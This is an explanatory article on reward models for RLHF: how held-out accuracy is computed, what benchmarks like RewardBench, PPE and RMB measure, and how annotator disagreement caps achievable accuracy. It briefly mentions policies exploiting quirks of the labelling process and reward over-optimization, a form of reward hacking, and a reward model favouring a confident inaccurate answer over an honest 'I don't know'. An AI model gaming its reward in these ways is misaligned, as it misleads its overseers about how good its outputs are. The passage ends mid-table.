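# What reward model accuracy on held-out human comparisons does and does not establish

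## What the accuracy figure is and which preferences it might describe

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments so that responses people marked as better score higher. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, style and small differences in usefulness.

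Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it gives the higher score to the response marked as better. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), people use benchmark accuracy to compare reward models, select them and decide whether to trust them. In a typical use, *DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, tests two reward models against recorded human choices. On 195 coding comparisons, one model gave the human winner the higher score 73.9% of the time and the other 57.3%. On 120 mathematics comparisons, the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%. The paper concludes that the first model is "substantially more human-aligned".

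That conclusion is a claim about people, based on a count of matched labels. Whether the count supports the claim depends on where the labels come from, what the count leaves out, and which sense of "preference" is meant.

### From a judgment to a score

The training data consists of pairwise comparisons, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person marked as better. That person, the annotator, is usually a contractor following written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Many of the prompts came from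 OpenAI's customers. OpenAI told the annotators to infer what the customer had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. To save money, it collected a label from only one contractor for most comparisons.

Each record given to the reward model contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It omits the annotator's reasons and usually the strength of the preference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected confidence levels with its comparisons, but ignored them when checking annotators' choices against the researchers'.

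To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

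Training then works backwards from the choices to the scores. Developers take an existing language model and fit it with a small final layer that outputs a single number. The model scores both responses in a pair, and the formula converts the two scores into a probability for the choice the annotator actually made. The penalty, or loss, for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

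$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

The loss is about 0.05 if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, and about 3 if it gave 5%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Two features of the formula limit what a score can mean. The first is that the formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

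The other is an assumption about people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a single underlying strength, and choices are noisy readings of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this idea to a general model of choice called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. Here U is the option's expected utility to the chooser, and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. When β is zero, choice is random, and when β is large, the chooser almost always takes the best option. For two options the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score difference equal to β times the difference in utility. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish whether a wide gap between two scores comes from a response that is much better or from one that is slightly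 better in a way annotators reliably notice.

### Accuracy on five pairs

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a standard definition of accuracy. For a set S of comparisons that the reward model did not see in training,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{(\text{pairs with } r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{pairs with equal scores})}{\text{all pairs in } S}$$

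Take five invented comparisons. The probability column shows what the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the annotator's choice.

| Prompt | What separated the responses | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | Clear steps against rambling ones | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | Yes |
| Birthday message | Almost nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% | Yes |
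| News summary | Accurate against an invented quotation | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 88% | Yes |
| Painkiller dose for a child | Safe dose against an overdose | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 45% | No |
| Fix for a software bug | Working code against broken code | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 95% | Yes |

The chosen response has the higher score in four pairs out of five, so accuracy is 80%. If the two painkiller answers had tied, that pair would have counted as half correct and accuracy would have been 90%.

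A second reward model could order every pair the same way but with different gaps, scoring the chosen response 0.1 higher in the four correct pairs and 4 lower on the painkiller question. Its accuracy would also be 80%, but its average loss would be 1.32, against 0.36 for the first model, because it would give the safe dose a probability of only 2%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, accuracy reflects how a reward model ranks responses and ignores how far apart it scores them.

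Accuracy also ignores how much each human preference matters. The single error in the table falls on the one pair where a wrong answer could injure someone, but accuracy would still be 80% if the model had erred on the birthday message instead. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, describes two ways to recover some of this information. Meta tried a loss with a margin based on how strongly annotators rated their preference, which spread the reward scores into two separate clusters. It also had annotators rate the quality of single answers on a seven-point scale, with three reviews per answer, and found the reward scores well calibrated against those ratings overall. Such ratings bear on how good a response is, but an accuracy figure doesn't include them.

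Random guessing scores 50%, so an accuracy of 80% is three fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which is out of reach wherever annotators disagree with one another. The figure also depends on which pairs are counted. *DualEval* excludes ties by counting only comparisons with a decisive human winner. Small test sets add sampling error. With 195 pairs, chance alone could shift a figure of 73.9% by about six points in either direction.

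Theoretical work often defines accuracy against something other than labels. In their proofs, Razin, Wang and colleagues count a reward model as correct on a pair when it orders the two responses as a "ground truth reward" would, meaning an assumed function that encodes the traits developers want. Nobody can consult this function, so in practice annotators' labels stand in for it. A benchmark figure of 80% therefore measures agreement with the labels, and it reflects agreement with the ground truth only to the extent that the labels match it.

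### What "held out" can mean

A held-out comparison is one that was not used in training, but it may still closely resemble the training data. How broad a claim the accuracy figure supports depends on what in the test data was new.

Holding out pairs alone is the easiest test, because the training data can already imply the answers. If an annotator ranked A above B and B above C, and those two comparisons go into training, they determine the answer to a test comparison of A and C. Ouyang and colleagues encountered the same dependence between pairs in training. When they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

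Holding out prompts tests whether the scores carry over to new requests. Ouyang and colleagues also split their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a reward model could do well only because one customer sends many similar requests.

Responses can be new as well, in the sense that a different language model wrote them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, built four test sets to pull these kinds of novelty apart:

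- training prompts, with fresh responses from the same 17 language models that wrote the training responses
- new prompts, with responses from those 17 models
- training prompts, with responses from four other models
- new prompts, with responses from the four other models

A reward model can keep improving on the first set while it stalls or gets worse on the rest, which Hong and colleagues define as over-optimization. Their labels came from another reward model instead of human judges, so the design isolates the effect of unfamiliar text and doesn't test how well a reward model predicts the preferences of new people.

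The source of the responses matters because, during RLHF, the reward model scores the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead if those prompts or responses differ much from the ones in the benchmark.

Test data can also differ from the training data in wording or subject matter, and a reward model that handles one change well may not handle the other. Razin, Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which derive a score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of a response. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons. The ordinary models were more accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains. *reWordBench* (2025) is a benchmark for changes in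 wording. It transforms the inputs, for instance by paraphrasing them, and measures how far ranking accuracy drops.

Finally, the held-out comparisons can come from new annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out annotators and 72.4% on those whose labels were used in training. The small gap is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. But the held-out annotators had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result applies to similar contractors and has not been tested on the wider public. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. Success shows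 that the model fits that pool's judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

The label is still a paid worker's judgment of which response is better, whether the split tests on new prompts, new writers or new annotators.

### Which preference a label records

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. They add that the instructions, the fact that the work was a paid job and the identity of the employer influenced those preferences. Later in the paper, they describe the target as the user's inferred intention, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel on the differences between such targets.

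Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system might be aligned with. The invented examples below all start with a person telling an assistant to shorten a job application letter.

| Target | The system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person literally says | It deletes the last paragraph, since the letter is then shorter. |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means | It tightens the sentences and keeps every qualification. |
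| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It leaves the letter chatty, because the person has always sent chatty letters. |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | It keeps the line about a career break, because this employer rejects letters with unexplained gaps. |
| Interests | what is good for the person, objectively speaking | It advises against the job, whose night shifts would damage the person's health. |
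| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | It takes out a degree the person never earned. |

The six can come apart even in so small a case, and a system that does well by one may do badly by another.

This list has no separate entry for paid comparisons. Suppose an annotator reads two shortened versions of the letter and marks the second as better. The annotator has not given the assistant an instruction. The intention at issue is the applicant's, and the annotator can only guess at it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess may differ from what the user meant. Gabriel's discussion of revealed preferences concerns accounts based on behaviour rather than expressed opinion, but the annotator is expressing an opinion, not choosing a letter to send with a job depending on it.

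Such an opinion is usually called a stated preference, which is what a person says is better when asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the same term for the direct comparisons between options that reward models are trained on. They contrast stated preferences with the revealed preferences of economics, which are inferred from the choices people make when something is at stake for them. An idealized preference, Gabriel's fourth entry, is what a person would prefer if informed and reasoning well. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems should aim at revealed or idealized preferences at all, but both differ from stated preferences, and people may mean either when they say that a reward model has learned what humans prefer.

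A stated preference can still be evidence about the other kinds of preference. Someone who marks the clearer of two explanations as better would probably also choose it for their own use, and might stand by the choice after learning more about the subject. The strength of the evidence varies with the question. An annotator can see at a glance that a letter is too long, but may not be able to check a medical answer in the time they have.

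### From matched labels to human preferences

Saying that a reward model "captures human preferences" can mean any of six things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the later ones do not follow from the earlier ones.

1. The reward model predicts these labels. Held-out accuracy measures this directly, for comparisons like those in the test set.
2. It predicts other annotators' labels. This requires a test on people who supplied no training data, and the result reaches only as far as those people resemble the ones of interest.
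3. It tracks stable preferences. The same person would have to give the same answer on another day, or with the two responses in the opposite order. A label collected once cannot show whether they would.
4. It represents a population. The annotators would have to stand for the people the system will serve, and a single score would have to be a fair summary of their differing views.
5. It matches real choices. What people mark as better in a labelling task would have to agree with what they choose when they bear the consequences.
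6. It matches idealized preferences. The marked response would have to be the one people would still favour if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them.

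## How benchmarks and papers report agreement with human judgments

Developers usually measure held-out accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with an answer key. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardBench as the most common choice and reports more than 150 entries on its leaderboard. Most of RewardBench's answer key does not come from people choosing the response they liked better. The same is true of RewardBench 2 and RMB, and of half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

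### Who or what decided the right answer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses, most of them made or selected so that one response was plainly worse. The largest category, Reasoning, has 1,431 pairs, which compare working code with buggy code or a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one. Some Chat pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Chat Hard includes well-written responses that answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. In the Safety category, the right choice is a refusal if the request is dangerous, and an answer if the request is harmless and merely contains alarming words. The researchers validated the pairs by hand and kept the chosen responses similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, so that a reward model could not do well just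 by favouring long answers.

The overall RewardBench score also covers four older test sets, including human comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert and colleagues gave this group half as much weight as each of the other categories, partly because they considered the data noisy, so it contributes one ninth of the total.

For the successor benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. The way of telling good from bad varies by domain:

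- Factuality (475 prompts): two language models judged each response, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed.
- Precise instruction following (160): a program checked whether the response obeyed a rule such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Math (183): the most common answer among several models served as the reference, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
- Safety (450): GPT-4o applied written rubrics on when to comply, and people checked the results.
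- Focus (495): a language model altered the prompt slightly, so that the bad responses answered the wrong request.
- Ties (102): the researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

On RewardBench 2, a reward model earns a point only if it scores the good response above all three bad ones, except in the Ties domain, which has its own scoring rule. Random guessing earns the point 25% of the time. This format produces lower scores than pairwise comparison even when the reward model is no worse at telling good responses from bad. A model that orders each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the good response first on only 73% of prompts. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and some of that drop comes from the format rather than harder material.

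*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, which consists of two sets. The first contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed language models and vote for one or declare a tie. Accuracy on this set excludes ties. The second set has 2,555 prompts from established tests of mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 responses to each. Instead of relying on votes, this set uses programs to mark each response right or wrong, for instance by running the code. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy on five pairs drawn from each prompt's responses, each pair with one right and one wrong response.

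*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts from real users, but GPT-4 labelled the responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good response, then rated each response from 1 to 5 by how many it had. The higher-rated response in each pair was labelled as chosen. The researchers excluded pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more to keep the benchmark difficult. They report more than 18,000 pairs, although their counts by category add up to 17,131. *RMB* also includes lists in which a reward model must score one winner above at least two losers.

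The table sets the four benchmarks side by side. The top scores are those in the original papers, from 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Source of the right answer | Items | What earns a point | Chance | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly pairs built so that one response is worse, with checks by hand | 2,985 pairs, plus older test sets | Scoring the chosen response higher | 50% | 89.0% |
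| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models, deliberate errors and checks by hand | 1,865 prompts | Scoring the good response above three bad ones (except in Ties) | 25% | 84.1% |
| PPE, votes | One user's vote per pair | 16,038 votes | Matching the vote | 50% | 66.6% |
| PPE, correctness | Programs | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Scoring a right response above a wrong one | 50% | 69% |
| RMB, pairs | GPT-4's ratings | More than 18,000 pairs | Scoring the higher-rated response higher | 50% | 83.8% helpfulness, 81.4% harmlessness |

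The top scores listed in the PPE rows are from the reward model Athene-RM-70B, though a group of general language models acting as judges did slightly better on the votes, at 68.6%. Both top RMB scores are also from general language models.

### Clear cases and close calls

The same reward model can score much higher on one benchmark than on another. Starling-RM-34B chose correctly on 96.9% of RewardBench's Chat pairs and 88.5% of its Reasoning pairs, but it scored 77.4% on RMB's helpfulness pairs and matched 62.9% of PPE's votes. ArmoRM, the top model in the RewardBench paper, scored 97.3% on Reasoning and 74.3% on the older preference test sets.

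The pairs pose different problems, so these gaps do not mean that one score is right and the other inflated. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer is better for factual or otherwise clear reasons, so that a good reward model would be right every time. Frick and colleagues chose 20 strong language models for the voting set, expecting their responses to be hard to tell apart. If both responses are competent, one user may prefer the brief one and another the thorough one, and no reward model that sees only the text can match both users.

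Benchmark builders also remove many doubtful cases. Malik and colleagues discarded around 30% of their factuality items because the two judging models disagreed. They also excluded whole categories from the safety domain in which people dispute what an AI system should do, such as requests about subjective matters. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that also handle images, drops a comparison if its three annotators all give different answers or if most of them call it a tie. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a benchmark that kept language models' rankings only if two human checkers both accepted them.

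Filtering out the pairs on which people disagree makes a benchmark's answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the pairs that would best test a claim to have captured human preferences. A benchmark of clear cases mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise mistakes, irrelevant answers and unsafe content. This is relevant to human preferences, since people do prefer working code to broken code, but it covers only the preferences that people most easily agree on.

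A model that does better than another on clear cases can still be worse at predicting people's recorded choices. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues tested as an implicit reward model, scored 89.4% on Reasoning but 48.4% on the older preference sets, slightly worse than guessing. RM-Mistral-7B scored only 77.0% on Reasoning but 75.3% on the older sets, the highest figure there among the paper's top 20 open models. Some reward models had an advantage on the older sets because their developers had trained them on data from the same sources.

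Frick and colleagues draw the same distinction in their own data, where "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align". Agreement in their data also depends heavily on whether it is measured on individual votes or on rankings of language models. Athene-RM-70B matched about two votes in three, but when the researchers used its scores to rank the 20 language models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the one from human votes. Individual disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of votes. The reward model's scores are therefore much better evidence of which language models this crowd favours on average than of which response a particular user will choose.

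Very easy pairs also make it hard to tell which reward model is better. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 different language models and found that nearly all of them scored 90–95% on RewardBench's Chat category.

### Checking the answer keys against people

People can check labels that a program or a language model supplied. Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench and asked three annotators to choose the better response, with no ties allowed. The annotators agreed with RewardBench's labels on 74.8% of helpfulness pairs, 72.4% of Chat Hard pairs and 89.1% of harmlessness pairs, and with RMB's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

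The discrepancy may arise partly because one study counted majority verdicts and the other counted individual choices. If three people each agreed with a label 75% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would agree with it 84% of the time, still well below 98%. The annotators' expertise probably matters too, since judging many RewardBench pairs correctly depends on noticing a subtle error that a specialist will look for and a quick reader will miss. The mix of items also differed. Both checks are too small to settle the matter, but together they suggest that RewardBench's labels are closer to experts' considered verdicts than to ordinary annotators' choices.

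If GPT-4's labels in RMB differ from people's choices on about a quarter of helpfulness pairs, a reward model could gain points by matching GPT-4 where people would choose otherwise. GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, has the highest overall score on RMB. This may be because its judgments resemble GPT-4's or because it is more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, scored highest on helpfulness, which suggests that resemblance to GPT-4 is not the whole explanation.

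### How accuracy becomes "human preferences"

Papers tend to describe reward models broadly at the start and the data more exactly later on. Lambert and colleagues open their abstract by saying that reward models are central to efforts to "align pretrained models to human preferences". In the appendix on limitations, they write that "we lack human preference data" and explain that they obtained the pairs for most subsets by semi-automatic methods. They add that the format of the reasoning items may give away the answer and that developers may have trained on some of the test material. These limitations do not appear in the abstract or on the leaderboard.

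The RMB paper makes a larger inference from labels to human preferences. Zhou and colleagues say their goal is to test whether a reward model can serve as a proxy for human preferences. In discussing results for particular tasks, they ask whether reward models can "accurately capture these nuanced preferences", meaning human ones, but the scores they discuss measure agreement with GPT-4. They report the human check and cite earlier work in which GPT-4's judgments were a good substitute for people's. However, their limitations section mentions AI feedback only as a reason for not validating one type of reward model, and does not discuss the use of an AI system to label the benchmark.

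Frick and colleagues have the best grounds for using the phrase, because real users cast the votes in PPE. They present these votes as a test of whether a reward model "aligns with human preference directly". They go further and call the votes "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference" because many different people contributed. Having many voters keeps the result from depending on a few individuals, but it doesn't make the voters representative, because they chose to visit a website for comparing language models and wrote their own prompts there. About 55% of the votes concern prompts in English. The paper's limitations section covers leaked test data and the small number of training runs the researchers could afford, but not who the voters were.

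Malik and colleagues are more careful. They acknowledge that labels from human or model preferences involve subjectivity, and give this as a reason for testing correctness instead. In a discussion of broader impact, they add that clear right and wrong answers avoid "biasing toward certain groups' preferences". This is a sensible reason for the design, but a high score on a benchmark that deliberately excludes group preferences cannot be evidence that a reward model represents them. The benchmark still contains some value judgments, since someone had to decide which requests an AI system should refuse.

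*DualEval* compared two reward models and concluded that one was more "human-aligned", a description that had at least some basis in recorded human choices. A high score on RewardBench 2 would indicate that a reward model usually ranks a correct, relevant and safe response above defective ones, but it would not support calling the model more "human-aligned". A PPE score measures how often the model predicts the votes of Chatbot Arena users.

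### The practical case for accuracy

Benchmark builders have a strong practical reason to use accuracy, even if it seems crude. A developer has to choose among many candidate reward models, and the fuller test is to train a language model with each one and see how people like the result. Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models, which took nine training runs and 12,190 new human votes. They describe the process as too expensive to repeat for every candidate.

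Malik and colleagues report that running RewardBench 2 on an average reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes. They tested more than 160 models in around 30 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. One reinforcement learning run used 16 processors for two days, or 768 processor-hours, which is about 25 times as much computing time as testing all the models on the benchmark.

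Accuracy is also easy to reproduce. Everyone tests on the same pairs with the same answer key, so two laboratories can compare their results without hiring annotators or agreeing on instructions. And because the benchmarks divide their items by subject, a developer can see where a reward model is weak. The leading model on RewardBench 2 in the 2025 paper scored 98.4% in the Focus domain but 66.3% on precise instruction following. The instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so chance could shift that score by about seven points either way, but the gap between the two scores is 32 points.

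Accuracy is most useful for exposing bad reward models. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three on preference data with flipped labels. These scored 42.0%, 21.9% and 6.1%, while every ordinary reward model in the same experiments scored at least 49.8%. RewardBench can reveal more specific faults. UltraRM-13b preferred a refusal to a dangerous response in only 18% of the relevant pairs, although it did very well at favouring answers to harmless requests. A developer could learn this in an afternoon of testing and avoid building a system on a reward model that favours dangerous answers.

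Held-out testing checks a reward model's predictions on new comparisons, where a model that had only memorised its training pairs would do no better than chance. Malik and colleagues strengthened this test by using mostly unpublished prompts and checking them for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Frick and colleagues can refresh the votes in their benchmark at any time, which also lets it keep up with newer language models.

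This argument justifies using accuracy to screen reward models, though more for rejecting them than for approving them. If a reward model for coding can't tell working code from broken code, that is a good reason to reject it, whatever else people want from it. Passing the same test doesn't show how it handles tone, level of detail or advice on which reasonable people differ. Malik and colleagues write that good benchmark scores are a prerequisite for successful RLHF "but they are not sufficient", since results also depend on how the reward model and the policy fit together.

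A benchmark becomes less useful for screening reward models as it becomes popular, because developers start to choose data and settings that raise their scores on it. Malik and colleagues found signs of this when they compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which the team had not tuned to either version. They suggest that the other developers may have optimised for the original. A leaderboard position can therefore overstate how well a reward model handles new material, even if its developers never trained it on the test pairs.

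## How annotator disagreement limits the accuracy a model can reach

Because annotators disagree with one another, accuracy on human votes has a ceiling below 100%. *DualEval* reports 74.2% accuracy for one reward model on 376 comparisons in its generic category. That could be close to the ceiling or well below it, depending on how much the voters would have disagreed.

Annotator agreement, the probability that two annotators give the same answer on the same pair, differs from the highest accuracy a model can reach. People often use agreement to judge how far a reward model is from that ceiling, but a model that matches the agreement rate has not necessarily reached the human limit, and a model that exceeds it is not necessarily superhuman.

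### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A on some pair and the rest would choose B. The test label comes from one annotator drawn at random, so a model that picks A is right with probability p, and a model that picks B is right with probability 1 − p. The text doesn't show which annotator supplied the label, so the best possible accuracy on the pair is max(p, 1 − p). Two randomly drawn annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both choose A or both choose B.

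Suppose 80% of annotators favour the same response on every pair in a dataset. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), but a model could reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the more popular response. A reward model with 75% accuracy would therefore beat human agreement by seven points without using any information that people lack. It only has to predict which response is more popular, whereas a randomly chosen annotator prefers the less popular one 20% of the time.

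In a second invented dataset, annotators are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the other 64%. Agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before. The ceiling is now also 0.68, since no model can do better than a coin toss on the split pairs. An accuracy of 75% on a large test set would suggest that test labels had leaked into training. Real data contain both unanimous and evenly split pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows one comparison of summaries with a unanimous vote and another with 11 votes for each side.

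These two datasets are the extreme cases of a general bound. Let m be the share of annotators on the more popular side of a pair, so that m is at least one half and agreement on the pair is m² + (1 − m)². Because 1 − m is no larger than m,

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 \le m^2 + m(1-m) = m$$

The ceiling on each pair is therefore at least as high as the agreement, and the same holds for the averages. For the upper limit, solving the agreement formula for m gives (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. This curve bends downwards, so spreading agreement unevenly over the pairs can only lower the average of m. For a dataset with mean agreement a,

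$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals the agreement rate a when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit when every pair has the same split. The range between these limits is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when agreement is 62.5%. The agreement rate alone can't narrow this range further, but the votes on each pair can if there are enough of them.

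### Majority labels and discarded pairs

Many datasets collect several votes per pair and keep the majority verdict as the label. This raises the ceiling wherever one response is more popular, because a group's verdict is less erratic than one person's. With five annotators and p = 0.8, the majority favours the popular response with probability

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + 10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 \approx 0.94$$

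With three annotators the figure is 0.90. In the first invented dataset, a reward model that scored 75% against single labels would score about 87% against five-person majorities, with no change in the model or in anyone's opinions. In the second dataset the ceiling would stay at 68%, because extra voters don't make an evenly split pair more predictable.

The same effect appears with averaged ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model against people's ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. Single ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.138, which caps a model's correlation with them at about 0.37. Averaging 7.4 ratings per image raised the cap to 0.737.

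Discarding close comparisons also raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred their choice and dropped every comparison with the weakest rating. Two accuracy figures are comparable only if the labels came from the same number of people and the developers filtered the pairs the same way.

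### Published agreement and model accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, supplied no training data and agreed 77.3% of the time.

The bound puts the highest accuracy a model could reach between 73% and 84%. The reward models' 72.4% accuracy on the annotators whose labels trained them therefore does not show that they had reached the limit, even though it nearly matches the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. If the agreement and accuracy figures cover similar pairs, the models' 69.6% accuracy on annotators left out of training was slightly worse than a fellow annotator would have managed, and it may have been as much as 14 points below the best possible accuracy.

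Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The bound doesn't apply to this figure because it assumes both people come from the same pool. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. A model can do this by learning which response most crowdworkers prefer. Suppose 80% of each group favoured the same response on every pair. A researcher and a crowdworker would agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picked the popular response would agree with researchers 80% of the time.

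The same paper illustrates how little a comparison with average human performance can settle. Its reward model scored 86% on a set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which another team had reported a mean human score of 75%. One of the model's confident mistakes was to score a polished but inaccurate account of US presidential elections well above an honest "I don't know".

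Recent figures from other kinds of comparison are often lower. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge generated video, includes 240 comparisons between the outputs of three video generators. Raters agreed on 59.4% of them on average, which puts the ceiling on model accuracy between 59% and 72%. Other pairs were built by introducing a controlled defect into a video, and people gave the intended answer on these between 84% and 100% of the time. The median reward model scored only 39.8% and 47.7% on the two types of defect that involved reused frames, which human disagreement can't explain because people scored 93% and 100% on them.

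*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, had three annotators choose one of four answers for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, and exactly two agreed on 52.54%. The paper describes this consistency as high, noting that random guessing would produce full agreement on only 6.25% of items. On average, a pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time. By the same reasoning as above, the accuracy ceiling with four options is between 57% and 74%. The annotators were clearly not guessing, but even a perfect model would miss at least a quarter of their individual answers.

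*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic quality scores predict which of two synthetic speech clips listeners prefer. On clips from four commercial systems, with 15 votes per pair, the best single predictor reached 52.8% accuracy. The paper compares this with a "human ceiling" of 76.4%, the share of listeners who sided with the majority on pairs with a clear majority. That ceiling is high partly because each listener helps form the majority they are compared with, and because selecting pairs with lopsided votes guarantees a large majority share even if the listeners are guessing. The predictors were also tested on pairs with narrow votes.

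In a better check, Asonitis and colleagues split the 15 listeners at random into two halves and compared the halves' majority verdicts, which agreed only 53% of the time. If we treat each half as a single annotator, the bound puts the highest possible accuracy in predicting one half's verdict between 53% and 62%. The predictors' failure looks much less severe against that limit. They were still good at detecting noise or odd pauses added to a clip, so the most likely explanation is that listeners had almost no shared preference between two clean clips.

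Professional designers agreed only a little more in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of comparisons between AI-generated graphic designs. The table lists annotator agreement and model accuracy for the four cases where both are available. The ceiling ranges come from the bound above and apply to predicting one annotator's judgments or, for speech, those of one half-panel.

| Who was compared with whom | Agreement | Range for the ceiling | Model accuracy, and what the model predicted |
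|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training annotators, with each other | 72.6% | 73–84% | 69.6%, choices of annotators left out of training |
| Anthropic researchers, with crowdworkers | About 63% | Bound does not apply | Slightly above the agreement figure, researchers' choices |
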